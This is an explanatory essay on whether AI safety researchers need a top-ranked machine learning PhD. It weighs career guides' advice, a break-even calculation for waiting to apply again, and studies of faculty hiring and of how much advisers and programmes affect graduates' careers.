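# Whether only top-ranked machine learning PhD programmes are worth it for AI safety careers

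## What career guides say about top machine learning PhD programmes

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. Much of the technical work consists of experiments on machine learning models, which learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. People who want to direct such work usually train by doing a PhD in machine learning, and career guides for the field often say it should be at a top programme. The guides differ on whether that means the top 5, top 10 or top 20, and on why the ranking matters.

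### The degree, the jobs and the rankings

A machine learning PhD usually takes five or six years in the United States, where students attend classes for the first two. In the UK it usually takes four years, all of them research, and applicants often need a master's degree first. These figures come from *Machine Learning PhDs*, a 2017 review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good through their work. Students spend most of their time programming, doing maths, reading papers and discussing ideas with collaborators. Their dissertation is often a collection of papers on related topics, especially in the US. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Papers at workshops, which are smaller meetings held alongside conferences, carry less weight.

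The adviser (in the UK, the supervisor) is the professor who oversees the student's research. Students may also learn from other professors, postdocs and each other, but only the adviser has the job of telling them whether an idea is good.

Whether someone needs a PhD depends on the job. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) uses a distinction drawn by Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, between research leads and research contributors. A lead proposes projects, sets their direction and decides how to respond to results. A contributor mainly carries out projects that others propose, often as an engineer. The roles overlap, since leads need to be able to run experiments and contributors need some judgement about what to try next. The guides tie the PhD to the lead role because most leads have one, though Rogers-Smith mentions ten people who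 were leading safety research without one in April 2022. Above all, a lead needs "research taste", the ability to judge whether a question is worth pursuing, and the case for a PhD is largely that it trains this.

Calling a programme "top" implies a ranking, and three kinds are common. Reputation surveys, such as the one U.S. News & World Report runs, ask academics to score other departments. Publication counts, such as CSRankings, add up the papers that a department's professors publish at selective conferences. Placement rankings look at where graduates end up, usually counting those who become professors. These rankings can differ widely for machine learning in particular, because a well-known department may have few people in the subject. Career guides seldom specify which ranking they mean. For example, 80,000 Hours in 2017 sent readers to a thread on the question-and-answer site Quora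 as a place to start.

Suppose graduates of top-10 programmes become research leads more often than other graduates do. Some of that gap would exist even if every programme taught equally well, because the top ten admit people who already have papers and strong references. Economists call this a selection effect. Only the rest of the gap matters when an applicant chooses a programme, since she would bring the same ability to any of them.

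### How 80,000 Hours has worded the advice

The 2017 review by 80,000 Hours ranks "research group prestige" first among the things to look for, meaning that the group regularly gets papers into the top machine learning conferences. The adviser ranks second, and 80,000 Hours warns against looking only at the university or department, because the adviser is "critical to your success". It advises students to look first for someone they can work well with and whose interests match theirs, and only then for someone famous. Famous professors tend to have more money and better connections, but are often too busy to comment on a student's work, so a rising junior professor can be the better choice.

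Secure funding, teaching load, the lab's atmosphere and the presence of researchers on topics the student thinks important, such as AI safety, come further down the list. The university's overall prestige appears only among the "nice-to-haves".

The 2017 review by 80,000 Hours considered the prestige of the research group rather than the department, so a productive group in a middling department would pass. The evidence was thin, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged this by calling the review a "shallow investigation". It drew on conversations with several people who had done or were doing machine learning PhDs, and on a computer science professor's online guide.

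By 2021, the 80,000 Hours review of technical safety research was asking readers whether they had a chance of getting into a top-five graduate school in machine learning. It offered this as a test of their chances of a job at one of the leading AI research centres, but added that a place at such a school was "not a requirement". The question gauges ability, so it would still be useful to someone who turned down a place and went straight into a job. The advice on the degree itself was vaguer. It said the usual first step was a PhD "at a good school" and gave no cut-off.

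The current version, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, tells readers in a summary near the top that if they could get into a top-10 machine learning PhD, this would put them "on track to become a research lead". It later says that getting into a top-20 programme takes roughly one workshop paper as first author and one paper at a major conference, such as NeurIPS or ICML, as third author. The top-10 sentence is ambiguous. It could mean that these programmes turn people into research leads or, as in 2021, that people strong enough to get in are strong enough to lead. The second reading comes close to describing a selection effect, and it gives no reason to avoid a programme ranked 30th.

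80,000 Hours' advice on whether to do a PhD at all covers the reader's long-term aim, the topic, the mentorship on offer and whether the reader copes well with long stretches of unsupervised work, but not the programme's rank. The organisation says that both quality of life and how much a student learns will depend on the supervisor, and advises readers to ask that supervisor's current and former students frank questions. The current edition of its general career guide, *How to get good at something useful*, mentions the department's reputation and the supervisor's mentorship in the same sentence and sets no cut-off for machine learning.

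None of these reviews states that a lower-ranked PhD is worthless, but plenty of readers seem to have come away believing something close to that. In a comment on *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, a forum post by a PhD student, one reader recalled 80,000 Hours being "quite vocal" that a PhD mostly makes sense only at a top-10 institution. In a thread titled *Career advice*, another reader had the impression that 80,000 Hours' material generally assumed a top-five university as the goal. The reader was considering a move to Berlin, where the highest-ranked university for computer science stood at 55th, and could not tell whether any of the advice applied.

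The memory may come from a talk, a podcast or an advising call, or from advice about another subject. Among 80,000 Hours' written reviews, the strictest rank test is in *Philosophy academia*, which treats the ability to get into a top-15 programme as one of two signs that a person should consider the career, and advises most people who pass to explore other careers first. It would be odd to apply that rule to machine learning, because machine learning PhDs lead to many good jobs outside universities, while philosophy PhDs lead to few.

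One passage does tell some people to think again about a PhD. 80,000 Hours' *Academic research*, a review of academic careers in general, says that readers who cannot find a place with a research group working on an important problem "may want to reconsider". This advice depends on what the group studies, not on the programme's rank. The review also notes that elite universities produce most professors, but that applies only to people who want to become one.

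### Gleave's case for top groups

The fullest argument for aiming high comes from Adam Gleave, who now runs the safety research nonprofit FAR AI. He was a PhD student at Berkeley, and involved in admissions there, when he wrote *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (2020). He advised applicants to aim for top groups and to give programme quality more weight than the chance to work on topics they consider important. He had four reasons:

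- Only the top universities have professors across the whole range of AI research. A student can often find a great professor in one area at a second-tier university, but in effect commits to that area before starting, and students very commonly change topic.
- Much of the value of a PhD comes from conversations with other students on the programme.
- In fast-moving areas, published papers lag behind what people are doing, so a student outside the top groups struggles to compete.
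- Prestige still seems to matter when universities hire professors.

These reasons differ in how far they support choosing a programme by rank. Rank is a fair if rough guide to a department's range of professors and the quality of its students. Keeping up with a fast-moving area depends on the group and whom it talks to, which is closer to what 80,000 Hours had in mind in 2017. The hiring argument does not apply to someone headed to a company or a nonprofit. In giving the first reason, Gleave also concedes that most of the disadvantage he describes disappears for an applicant who already knows she wants to work on, say, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and has found a great professor for it. How often applicants are right about this is a separate question. Gleave presented the guide as personal opinion and linked to a study only for the hiring claim.

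Gleave concluded that if the first round of applications brings no offer from a top group, it is probably worth taking one or two years out to gain research experience before starting a PhD. He argued that research experience, as shown by papers and references, is the deciding factor in admission. In his view, an applicant with no publication is extremely unlikely to get into a top-five programme, and time spent raising already decent grades is mostly wasted.

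Rogers-Smith thought a year or more as a research assistant might be worthwhile, since publishing two papers before the final year of a degree is hard and takes luck. Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave similar advice in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. He said applicants should publish at least one paper before applying and find a supervisor with a lot of time for them. The interview's summary of his advice doesn't mention rank.

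Gleave returned to the subject in 2024 and defended the PhD as the best default for people who want to become research leads. He argued that testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced researcher can often see quickly whether it is promising, so a student with such a mentor gets useful feedback every week instead of twice a year. The student also learns to predict the judgement of many good researchers, not only the adviser's. For this reason, Gleave said, it matters enormously where someone does a PhD. He considered professors in top departments comparable to senior team leads at the best industry labs.

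The mechanism is plausible, but it concerns the people within reach. A department's rank is a proxy for that, and sometimes a poor one.

Gleave also wrote that although a PhD might be better for most people, working as a machine learning engineer at a top safety nonprofit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety. His point was that the best option on one path usually beats the typical option on another. This is the closest these guides come to a verdict on lower-ranked programmes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the programme also lacks safety researchers and the alternative is an excellent job that few applicants can get. The comparison doesn't cover a low-ranked department with a good safety-focused group, or a student whose other option is a mediocre job.

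The absence of safety researchers may explain much of that. Gleave conceded that a PhD by default teaches students to make research ideas work, but does very little to teach them whether a result matters for safety unless others in the programme care about the question. In 2020 he had ranked programme quality above topic. That ranking is harder to defend if a student without safety-minded colleagues misses part of what a safety research lead has to know.

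A PhD can be the better choice for people without an excellent job offer. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, written by someone who left a German PhD in technical safety, argues against the degree on most counts but accepts that mid-to-high-tier programmes are often easier to get into than safety organisations. Someone who has tried and failed to get a safety job might reasonably take a place on one of these programmes.

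The agreement among these guides comes mostly from a small group of well-informed people who read each other's drafts, so not all of the guides are independent sources. Rogers-Smith says he copied material from Gleave and Shah. 80,000 Hours says its current review is based largely on Rogers-Smith's guide, which is the source of the publication bar for top-20 programmes, and thanks Gleave and Shah for reviewing the text.

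### What a two-year wait has to gain

Gleave's advice to take a year or two out has a downside, and we can estimate its size with simple arithmetic. In this illustrative example, someone has an offer from a lower-ranked programme but could wait two years to try for a top one. Either PhD takes five years. Her work has no value until she graduates, and it stops mattering T years from now, perhaps because AI systems have taken over the research or because the important decisions have already been made.

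She has T − 5 useful years if she accepts now and T − 7 if she waits. Waiting breaks even if each year of work after the top programme is worth (T − 5)/(T − 7) times as much as a year after the other one. That ratio is about 1.67 when T = 10 and 1.15 when T = 20.

If the top offer comes only with probability p, and the fallback is no better than the offer she gave up, the required multiple rises to 1 + 2/(p(T − 7)). The table shows the results for a guaranteed offer and for a 50% chance of one, along with the case where she takes only one year out.

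| Horizon (T) | One year out, offer certain | One year out, even odds | Two years out, offer certain | Two years out, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 20 years | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.31 |

With a twenty-year horizon, the wait looks like a reasonable bet. With ten years and even odds, the top programme has to make the same person's work more than twice as valuable to justify the wait, which is a high bar for any department. Comparing graduates of the two programmes would overstate the multiple because of the selection effect, and none of the guides gives an estimate that corrects for it.

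Some of the assumptions overstate the loss from waiting. A year as a research assistant teaches something and may produce useful work. 80,000 Hours also objects to treating a PhD as pure delay, since students can do valuable research along the way. If PhD years counted in full, the ten-year figure for a certain offer would fall from 1.67 to 10/8, or 1.25. A person with no offer gives up much less by waiting. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should consider applying for grad school* (2017) adds that a rejection one year often does not hurt an application the next, and that its readers sometimes underrate their chances at top programmes. An ambitious first application therefore risks little, but waiting two years is still a significant loss of time.

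The same article contains an older, similar calculation about whether to do a PhD at all. 80,000 Hours assumed that work loses 8% of its value for each year of delay. On that assumption, a student who spends eight years on the degree, finishes at 33 and retires at 70 would have to be more than twice as productive afterwards for the PhD to be worthwhile. At the same discount rate, and with retirement still distant, a student who waits two years before starting a five-year PhD would have to be about 1.2 times as productive afterwards for the wait to be worthwhile. So the case against waiting depends mostly on whether the time horizon is short.

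In its current review of safety research, 80,000 Hours considers it plausible that AI will transform society by the end of the 2030s, but says it is highly uncertain about any such estimate. For a student starting in 2027, the end of that decade is about 12 years away. With T = 12, a two-year wait is worthwhile only if the multiple is at least 1.4 when the top offer is certain, or 1.8 at even odds. In 2024, Gleave estimated that becoming a research lead takes around five years. He thought the path unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within that time, but much stronger for someone who expects it in ten years. That person would have about five years of work as a lead, or three after a two-year wait.

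If the horizon in the example is five years or less, neither PhD finishes in time, so both options score zero. Very short horizons therefore affect whether to start a PhD, but hardly at all whether to wait for a better one. Rogers-Smith made the first point in 2022, arguing that PhDs do not look good if advanced AI is five years away and that the problem is much smaller at fifteen years. Someone thinking of waiting should worry about horizons between about five and twelve years, where a student who starts now gets some useful work done and one who waits loses much or all of it. A person who gives equal weight to ten and twenty years would need a multiple of 1.25 with a certain offer, and 1.5 with even odds.

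## What career records show about programme rank

Most records that link PhD programmes to later careers cover professors, whose CVs are usually public. Nobody appears to have compared how machine learning graduates from programmes of different rank fare in companies, nonprofits or safety work. The available evidence therefore covers faculty jobs and published papers. It is directly relevant to Gleave's remark that prestige matters when universities hire professors, but only indirectly relevant to the other benefits the guides expect from a top programme.

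### How a hiring network becomes a ranking

A hiring network shows where departments' PhD graduates become professors. Each department is a point, and each professor is an arrow from the department where she earned her PhD to the one that hired her. Researchers then look for the order of departments that has the fewest arrows going from a lower department to a higher one. They call this a minimum violation ranking. If several orders tie, a department's rank is its average position across them.

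Suppose three departments, A, B and C, have hired 14 of each other's graduates as professors. A has placed four graduates at B and three at C, B has placed five at C and one at A, and C has placed one at B. The departments are ranked in the order that has the fewest graduates moving to a higher-ranked department. That order is A, B, C, in which two of the 14 professors (14%) have moved up, compared with at least five in every other order.

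The result is a placement ranking that needs no opinion survey. In computer science, it mostly agrees with the U.S. News survey. *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (Way, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) reports a squared correlation of 0.80 between the two.

The share of professors who move up is low partly because the ranking method picks the order that makes it low. To check how much this matters, Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, randomly shuffled who hired whose graduates, kept each university's totals of graduates placed and professors hired, and ranked the shuffled networks again. In 94 of 107 fields, the real network had significantly fewer upward moves than the shuffled ones, so most of these hierarchies are real.

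The share also doesn't measure an applicant's chance of moving up. In the example, A's seven graduates couldn't move up because no programme ranked above A, while the only graduate of C who became a professor did move up.

### How closely PhD rank predicts a faculty job

Aaron Clauset, Samuel Arbesman and Daniel Larremore published the best-known study of this kind in 2015, covering more than 16,000 professors of computer science, business and history. A quarter of universities had trained between 71% and 86% of the professors, depending on the field (Clauset 2015, *Slate*). In computer science, 18 universities had trained half of the professors. Way, Larremore and Clauset used the same data and found that only 12% of computer science professors worked somewhere more prestigious than where they had trained.

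Newer data barely change these figures. Wapman and colleagues studied 295,089 professors at 368 US universities between 2011 and 2020. In mathematics and computing, 13% worked at a higher-ranked university than the one that trained them. CU Boulder (2022), the team's university, reported 12% for computer science alone and 6% for economics. Across all subjects, about a fifth of universities had trained 80% of the professors with US doctorates.

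These are counts of professors, and a large programme will supply more of them than a small one even if graduates of both have the same chance of becoming one. Wapman and colleagues showed that faculty size does not explain the concentration, but they did not count PhD graduates, so an applicant can't use their figures to estimate her chance of becoming a professor after a given programme. They also cautioned against using the results to predict individual careers.

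Dies, Liu and Eliassi-Rad came closer to an individual forecast in *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks* (2025). They studied 1,974 computer scientists who started their first US faculty job between 2010 and 2020, ranked departments by CSRankings, and tested their predictions on the people who started in 2018–2020. Their simplest rule predicted that people with a PhD from a top-10 department would get a job at a top-10 department. Among the new professors, 36% of those with a top-10 PhD got a top-10 job, and 67% of those who got a top-10 job had a top-10 PhD.

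Overall, 22% of the group got top-10 jobs, which implies a rate of about 12% for those without a top-10 PhD. New professors with a top-10 PhD were three times as likely to start at a top-10 department as those without one. The gap is large, but it includes the selection effect, and the comparison leaves out everyone who didn't become a professor.

Dies and colleagues concluded that a highly ranked PhD appears to be necessary, but not sufficient, for a top faculty job. But a third of the people in top-10 jobs had trained elsewhere, so their data don't support the claim that it is necessary. Some of that third may have come from strong foreign universities, since the ranking covered only US departments and the researchers gave unlisted universities an average rank.

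Publication records predicted jobs at top-10 departments better than PhD rank did. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.22 and perfect prediction scores 1, the best model using only PhD rank scored 0.35 and the best using only publication records scored 0.41. Combining both with co-author networks raised the score to 0.46. The comparison slightly favours publications, because the researchers counted papers written with top-10 professors as part of the publication record, and students at top-10 departments have more chances to write those. When the researchers loosened the cutoff for a good job to the top 20 or beyond, PhD rank became the better predictor. Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, also found that PhD prestige was the most important predictor of where computer scientists work, and that a student's co-authors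 added predictive power.

### Where people trained against where they work

A top programme could get someone a better job without making her a better researcher. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, tried to separate these effects. They had career records for 2,453 professors at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the US and Canada. For each professor, they counted papers and new citations in the five years before and the five years after the first faculty job began, excluding the year of the move.

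They then paired professors who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had trained at departments of different prestige. They also paired professors with similarly prestigious PhDs and similar early records who had gone on to work at departments of different prestige. Both times, they tried to match the pairs on age, gender, subfield and postdoctoral training.

| | Similar workplace, different PhD | Similar PhD and early record, different workplace |
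|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared on papers | 359 | 194 |
| Average advantage in papers over five years | No significant difference | 5.1 |
| Pairs in which the person from the more prestigious department published more | 52.1% | 57.4% |
| Average advantage in citations over five years | 301 | 344 |

Workplace prestige, but not PhD prestige, predicted how much people published. People with prestigious PhDs were still cited more, but some of those citations may be to papers written during the PhD, because the count includes new citations to all of a person's earlier work.

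Larremore, one of the researchers, said of the result in Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* that once someone has a faculty job, "the training then doesn't matter". That claim is stronger than the data support. With 359 pairs, the 52.1% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the 57.4% has one of about seven. The ranges overlap, so the study could have missed a modest training effect.

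A more serious problem is that everyone in the sample had already won a faculty job. Suppose a department hires anyone it expects to write 20 papers in five years, and a top programme adds four papers to any student's output. A graduate of the top programme gets the job if she would have written 16 papers without that training, while a graduate of a weaker programme has to be able to write 20 without it. Once hired, both write 20, so comparing them would show no training effect even though the true effect is four papers. If departments forecast well, we would expect colleagues to have equal output whether or not top programmes train people better.

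The records give some sign that graduates of weaker programmes need a better publication record to get the same job. In the 2016 study, professors who had moved up the ranking had somewhat stronger publication records around the time they started than those who had moved down, by about a tenth of a standard deviation at the median. Way, Larremore and Clauset did not report testing that difference. The 2019 study, however, found no significant link between PhD prestige and papers published before the first job among 555 professors who had not yet come up for tenure. The p-value was 0.067, close to the usual threshold of 0.05. That test also pooled departments of every rank, so it can't show whether those from weaker programmes needed a better record for the same job.

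Departures may hide more of the effect. The researchers sampled people who were on the faculty in 2011, some of whom had started decades earlier, so they missed anyone who had already left. Wapman and colleagues found that, across US universities, professors trained outside the small group of universities that train most faculty were nearly twice as likely to leave in a given year. If the less productive ones left first, the weaker programmes would look better than they were.

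The workplace result has a similar weakness, since hiring committees see things that a publication count misses, such as reference letters and job talks. Way and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that the qualities these reveal should already have shown up in the early records they used to match people. They also found that selection, pressure to match colleagues and the departure of less productive staff each explained little of the advantage of prestigious departments. The remaining explanation was the help a department gives its professors. Later work by Zhang and colleagues supports this, according to the summary in *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023). They compared researchers who moved in mid-career and attributed the extra output largely to having more funded graduate students and postdocs.

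A professor at a top department publishes more partly because other people, including students, work in her group. Her publication record is therefore weak evidence of how much those students learn. A safety researcher at a company or nonprofit also gets her colleagues and computing power from her employer rather than from a university department.

Even if a prestigious PhD provides no better training, it can raise a person's output by getting her into a better workplace. Comparing people who already work at the same level leaves out this benefit, but it matters to an applicant, who doesn't have the job yet. For someone who wants to be a professor, the threefold gap in top-10 jobs suggests the benefit could be considerable. Outside universities, it depends on whether employers give similar weight to the PhD's prestige.

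### How much graduates of the same programme differ

The computer science studies start from people who became professors, so they miss the graduates who did not. Economists have followed whole graduating classes and found wide differences even within the best programmes. *Scholarly Collaboration Between Economics Ph.D. Recipients and Their Dissertation Advisors* (Hilmer and Hilmer, 2007) cites an earlier finding that roughly 30% of graduates from the top tier published no academic article within nine years. The study itself counted the articles published up to the end of 2002 by 1,888 people who took PhDs at top-30 programmes between 1990 and 1994.

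| Programme rank | Published any article | Published in a top-five journal |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 78% | 29% |
| 7–15 | 67% | 16% |
| 16–30 | 62% | 10% |

Conley and Onder (2014), in *The Research Productivity of New PhDs in Economics*, used a much harsher standard, converting each graduate's output into equivalents of one paper in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal. Six years after the PhD, the median graduate of the top ten departments had produced the equivalent of less than 0.03 papers. Conley and Onder called department rank a "surprisingly poor" predictor of research success. For instance, Carnegie Mellon's graduates at the 85th percentile of their class outperformed their counterparts at Stanford, Berkeley, Chicago and Pennsylvania. Carnegie Mellon is unlikely to have admitted stronger students than those departments, though when many departments are compared, a few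 will beat their rank by luck.

The harsh standard explains some of this. *Surprisingly high non-success?*, a blog post by the economist Sundstrom (2014), pointed out that an article in the best journal of economic history counted as about a twentieth of a paper. By his calculation, an enviable record of ten such articles, six of them co-authored, would count as about a third of a paper. He also objected that the method treats people who chose jobs outside universities as failures. The same objection would apply to AI safety, where a graduate who joined a company's safety team and wrote mostly internal reports would score close to zero, however useful her work was.

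In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) used a less demanding test, whether graduates of eight elite US universities had published at least one article in any of 137 well-cited journals, and still found large differences. Among people who left the economics departments between 1994 and 2017, 38% to 58% had done so within six years, depending on the university. Fifteen years after the PhD, the universities differed much less in the share of graduates still publishing each year, but the early differences in the share who had ever published remained. Nearly 70% of Princeton's graduates eventually published in one of these journals, compared with fewer than half of Chicago's.

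These figures give a rough idea of whether a better programme could justify a two-year wait. With a ten-year horizon and a guaranteed offer, each later year of work would have to be 1.67 times as valuable to make up for the wait. In Hilmer and Hilmer's data, graduates of the top six programmes were about 1.3 times as likely to publish at all as graduates of programmes ranked 16–30, and 2.9 times as likely to publish in a top-five journal. The first ratio is below 1.67 even before any correction for selection. The second stays above 1.67 only if no more than about two-thirds of the extra success comes from having admitted stronger students. Waiting therefore looks better to someone who thinks most of the value of research lies in a few exceptional papers.

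## Whether the adviser matters more than the programme

Graduates of the same programme turn out very differently, so its rank can't fully explain how they do. Ability and luck explain some of the difference, but researchers who give advice on PhDs often say the adviser matters most. They mostly mean adviser fit, which is whether a professor's interests, time and way of working suit a particular student. Economists have instead studied adviser prominence, which is easier to measure, using how much a professor publishes or how often others cite her. A prominent adviser can be a poor fit, so these studies only partly test the advice.

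### What an adviser gives a student

Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, suggests in a guide to picking a graduate school that applicants should perhaps choose an adviser rather than a school. In his view, many new machine learning students can already come up with ideas and carry them out, but they lack a research style, a sense of what good research looks like. They pick it up from their adviser and lab mates, largely without noticing. He cites Harriet Zuckerman, who interviewed American Nobel laureates and found that future laureates gained more from absorbing the style of successful scientists than from money or equipment. But eminent scientists can choose their students, so some of these laureates might have done as well with someone else.

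Gleave similarly argues that weekly feedback trains research judgement, but a student only gets that feedback if the adviser has time to give it. He thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. He was writing about independent researchers, but a new PhD student presumably needs at least as much.

Famous professors may not have time to advise a beginner closely. Dettmers says that hands-off advisers, who comment on whether an idea is promising but don't help with the details, are usually more senior. Senior advisers also tend to have better connections and larger groups, where postdocs and older students can give detailed help. Gleave likewise suggests that new students work closely with a junior professor who has plenty of time, a postdoc or a senior PhD student. A busy adviser is therefore less of a problem for a beginner in a group with experienced members.

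People disagree about how much harm a bad adviser does. A commenter under Gleave's 2024 essay objected that many PhDs teach bad methods, reward writing that obscures instead of explaining, and sometimes give students reasons to commit fraud. The commenter thought that for someone whose only offer is from an adviser who doesn't do clear, honest and high-quality research, "almost any other job will be better preparation for a research career".

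Gleave agreed that applicants should hold out for an honest and capable adviser, and said there were enough of them that applicants needn't compromise. But he thought the commenter's conclusion went too far. A PhD trains students to compare results against a baseline, repeat experiments with different random seeds and report confidence intervals, and none of this requires a stellar adviser. Students also learn from classes, lab mates, postdocs and peer review. Most of the people he had seen work under a flawed adviser became fine researchers, though he admitted that the admissions process might explain much of that.

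If Gleave is right, a good department partly protects a student from a bad adviser, which is a reason to care about the programme. This protection is strongest when the adviser is absent or mediocre, and weaker when the adviser's research is dishonest or careless, because the student's lab mates have learned from the same person.

### The risk of choosing a school for one person

Dettmers warns against picking a school because of a single professor. The relationship may not work out, so he recommends having another professor to switch to, or two advisers from the start.

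The adviser may also leave. Angrist and Diederichs tracked 364 economists who advised many PhD students and changed institution. The number of students finishing under them at the old institution fell sharply when they moved and was close to zero four years later. Some students evidently finished under an adviser who had already left, but the data don't show what happened to the others. A move to an AI company could be harder on a student than a move to another university, because she can't transfer her degree to a company.

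Students' own interests change too. Dettmers found that about two-thirds of his friends in the second year of their PhDs had changed research direction completely, many of them during the first year, though most stayed within a broad area such as robotics or language. The sample is small and informal, but it supports Gleave's 2020 argument for departments with a wide range of professors, because an applicant who has found a great professor for interpretability may want a different topic a year later.

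That professor could still be the right choice if his interests are broad or if he is happy to follow a student into a new topic, as Dettmers thinks senior professors often are. A student is safer in a department where two or three people could supervise her, and the department's overall rank is a poor guide to whether it has them.

### Prominent advisers compared with top programmes

Economists have tried to separate the adviser's effect from the programme's by comparing students who had different advisers at similarly ranked programmes, and students who had similar advisers at differently ranked programmes. *Dissertation advisors and initial job placements for economics PhD recipients* (Hilmer and Hilmer, 2007) covers the first jobs of 1,447 people who earned doctorates at top-30 programmes between 1990 and 1994. The table shows how much the adviser and the programme each changed the chance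 of starting at a top US university, with the other factor, the field and some personal characteristics held fixed.

| Comparison | Change in the chance of a top US university job |
|---|---|
| Adviser among the world's top 250 economists, against one outside the top 1,000 | +14.8 points |
| Adviser ranked 251–1,000, against one outside the top 1,000 | +14.7 points |
| Programme ranked 1–6, against one ranked 16–30 | +24.6 points |
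| Programme ranked 7–15, against one ranked 16–30 | +8.3 points |

Hilmer and Hilmer concluded that the adviser's standing appeared to matter more than the programme's reputation. Adviser rank predicted more kinds of job than programme rank did, including posts at the US Federal Reserve, but the programme gave the largest gain for the top university jobs. The most famous advisers did no more for their students than those ranked 251–1,000, so an applicant seems to gain little by insisting on a famous one.

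Connections may explain part of the adviser's effect. *Networks in the market for researchers* (Hafner and Hedtrich, 2024) found that about 21% of US PhD graduates in 2014 got their first job at a university where their adviser had a co-author. Such a link more than doubled the chance of a job at that university, even after adjusting for how well the graduate's topic matched the university's research. An adviser with contacts at AI companies or safety nonprofits might help in the same way, but this study covers only university jobs.

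The adviser looks more important when the outcome is publications. *Fishes, Ponds, and Productivity* (Hilmer and Hilmer, 2009) estimated that students of superstar advisers in lower-ranked programmes published more than students of less prominent advisers in top-ranked ones, both in total and in 36 leading journals. *Do More Productive Faculty Produce More Productive Students?* (Hilmer and Hilmer, 2005) studied 1,530 graduates in agricultural economics and found that the gap between programmes shrank greatly once it accounted for the adviser's rank.

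García-Suaza, Otero and Winkelmann (2019), in *Predicting early career productivity of PhD economists*, found that whether the adviser matters more than the programme depends on the department. They studied 1,976 people who finished economics PhDs between 2005 and 2010, and weighted each paper by its journal's citations. Six years after the PhD, graduates of the top 25 departments had published the equivalent of 0.92 *Quarterly Journal of Economics* papers on average, compared with 0.50 for other graduates.

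They then estimated the difference between having an average adviser and an outstanding one, defined as someone as productive as the 20 most productive advisers at top-25 departments. Among students who had not published with their adviser, having an outstanding one was associated with 0.31 more papers at departments outside the top 25, but no more at top-25 departments. At top-25 departments, the adviser's publication record predicted the student's only when the two had published together.

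An extra 0.31 papers would close most of the gap between the two groups of departments, but few applicants could find an adviser outside the top 25 who is associated with that large an increase. Such an adviser would be about three and a half standard deviations more productive than the average there. Applicants could more realistically hope for an adviser one standard deviation above that average, which is associated with only about 0.1 extra papers, or a quarter of the gap.

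The result for joint papers is hard to apply to machine learning, where students normally publish with their adviser. In economics, a joint paper can be a sign that the adviser favours the student. Hilmer and Hilmer, who studied such papers, expected professors to write only with their best students.

Murray, Stock and Hussey (2025), in *Mentor prestige, job market signals, and career outcomes in economics*, found a much weaker link. They followed one cohort from several programmes, and the prestige of the adviser and dissertation committee only weakly predicted graduates' careers, particularly for men and for graduates of top-tier programmes. Women from lower-tier programmes with highly prestigious advisers were more likely to start in a tenure-track job, but less likely to be in academia ten years after the PhD. If strong students tend to choose prestigious advisers, the link should overstate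 the adviser's effect. A weak link therefore counts against a large effect, although a study of one cohort could easily miss a moderate one.

### Why these comparisons can't settle it

Suppose a department has two advisers and ten students. Five would publish four papers each and five would publish two each, whoever advised them. If the five stronger students all choose the more famous adviser, her students will average four papers and her colleague's will average two. A regression would estimate her effect at two extra papers per student, though her actual effect is zero.

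Controlling for the programme doesn't help, because students and advisers are matched within programmes. It would help to control for students' ability, but economists seldom have data on it from before the PhD. García-Suaza and colleagues had no such data, so they warned against reading their results as causal.

Hilmer and Hilmer (2011), in *Is it where you go or who you know?*, compared students whose advisers had changed programmes. In their sample of 2,983 graduates, students who worked with such an adviser at the higher-ranked programme published significantly more than those who worked with the same person at the lower-ranked one. The adviser can't explain that difference, unless her advising improved between the two jobs. Hilmer and Hilmer suggested that prominent advisers' students may do well mainly because those students were able enough to get into top programmes. Better training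 at the higher-ranked programme would produce the same pattern, so the study doesn't show that rank itself helps.

### Two attempts to get around selection

In the example above, the department's students average three papers no matter which adviser each of them chooses. If the famous adviser left and the department kept admitting the same kind of students, the average would stay at three, whereas it would fall if her advising had been helping students write more papers.

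Angrist and Diederichs applied this idea to about 8,000 graduates of the eight elite universities in their study. Comparing individual students first, they found that students published about 7% more articles for each extra article their advisers had published, on average, in the previous five years. Students also published 25% more for each extra article per head by their advisers' earlier students. Angrist and Diederichs then compared averages for whole cohorts as the mix of advisers at each university changed, allowing for lasting differences between universities and for general trends.

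Only the advisers' own research still had a clear effect. One extra article per adviser was associated with about 0.16 more articles per student, an increase of roughly a tenth. The estimated effect of earlier students' success became smaller and too imprecise to rely on. A university's graduates showed little sign of improvement after it was joined by an adviser whose earlier students had been exceptionally successful.

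This method removes the effect of sorting within a university but not between universities. A department that hires active researchers may also attract better applicants, and its students' average outcomes would then rise even if the teaching did not improve. The results also come from eight elite universities, so they don't show whether a great adviser makes up for a weak department.

In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) studied what happened to PhD students when their departments lost professors for reasons unrelated to the students. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, most because they were Jewish and others because it considered them politically unreliable. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while many departments lost nobody. Using data on 690 people who earned mathematics PhDs between 1923 and 1938, Waldinger compared how students'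 results changed in departments that lost professors and in those that did not. He measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations.

An increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. These are large effects, given that 24% of all students in the sample published in a top journal and 19% became full professors. Waldinger accounted separately for the number of students per professor, so the effects don't simply reflect a shortage of staff.

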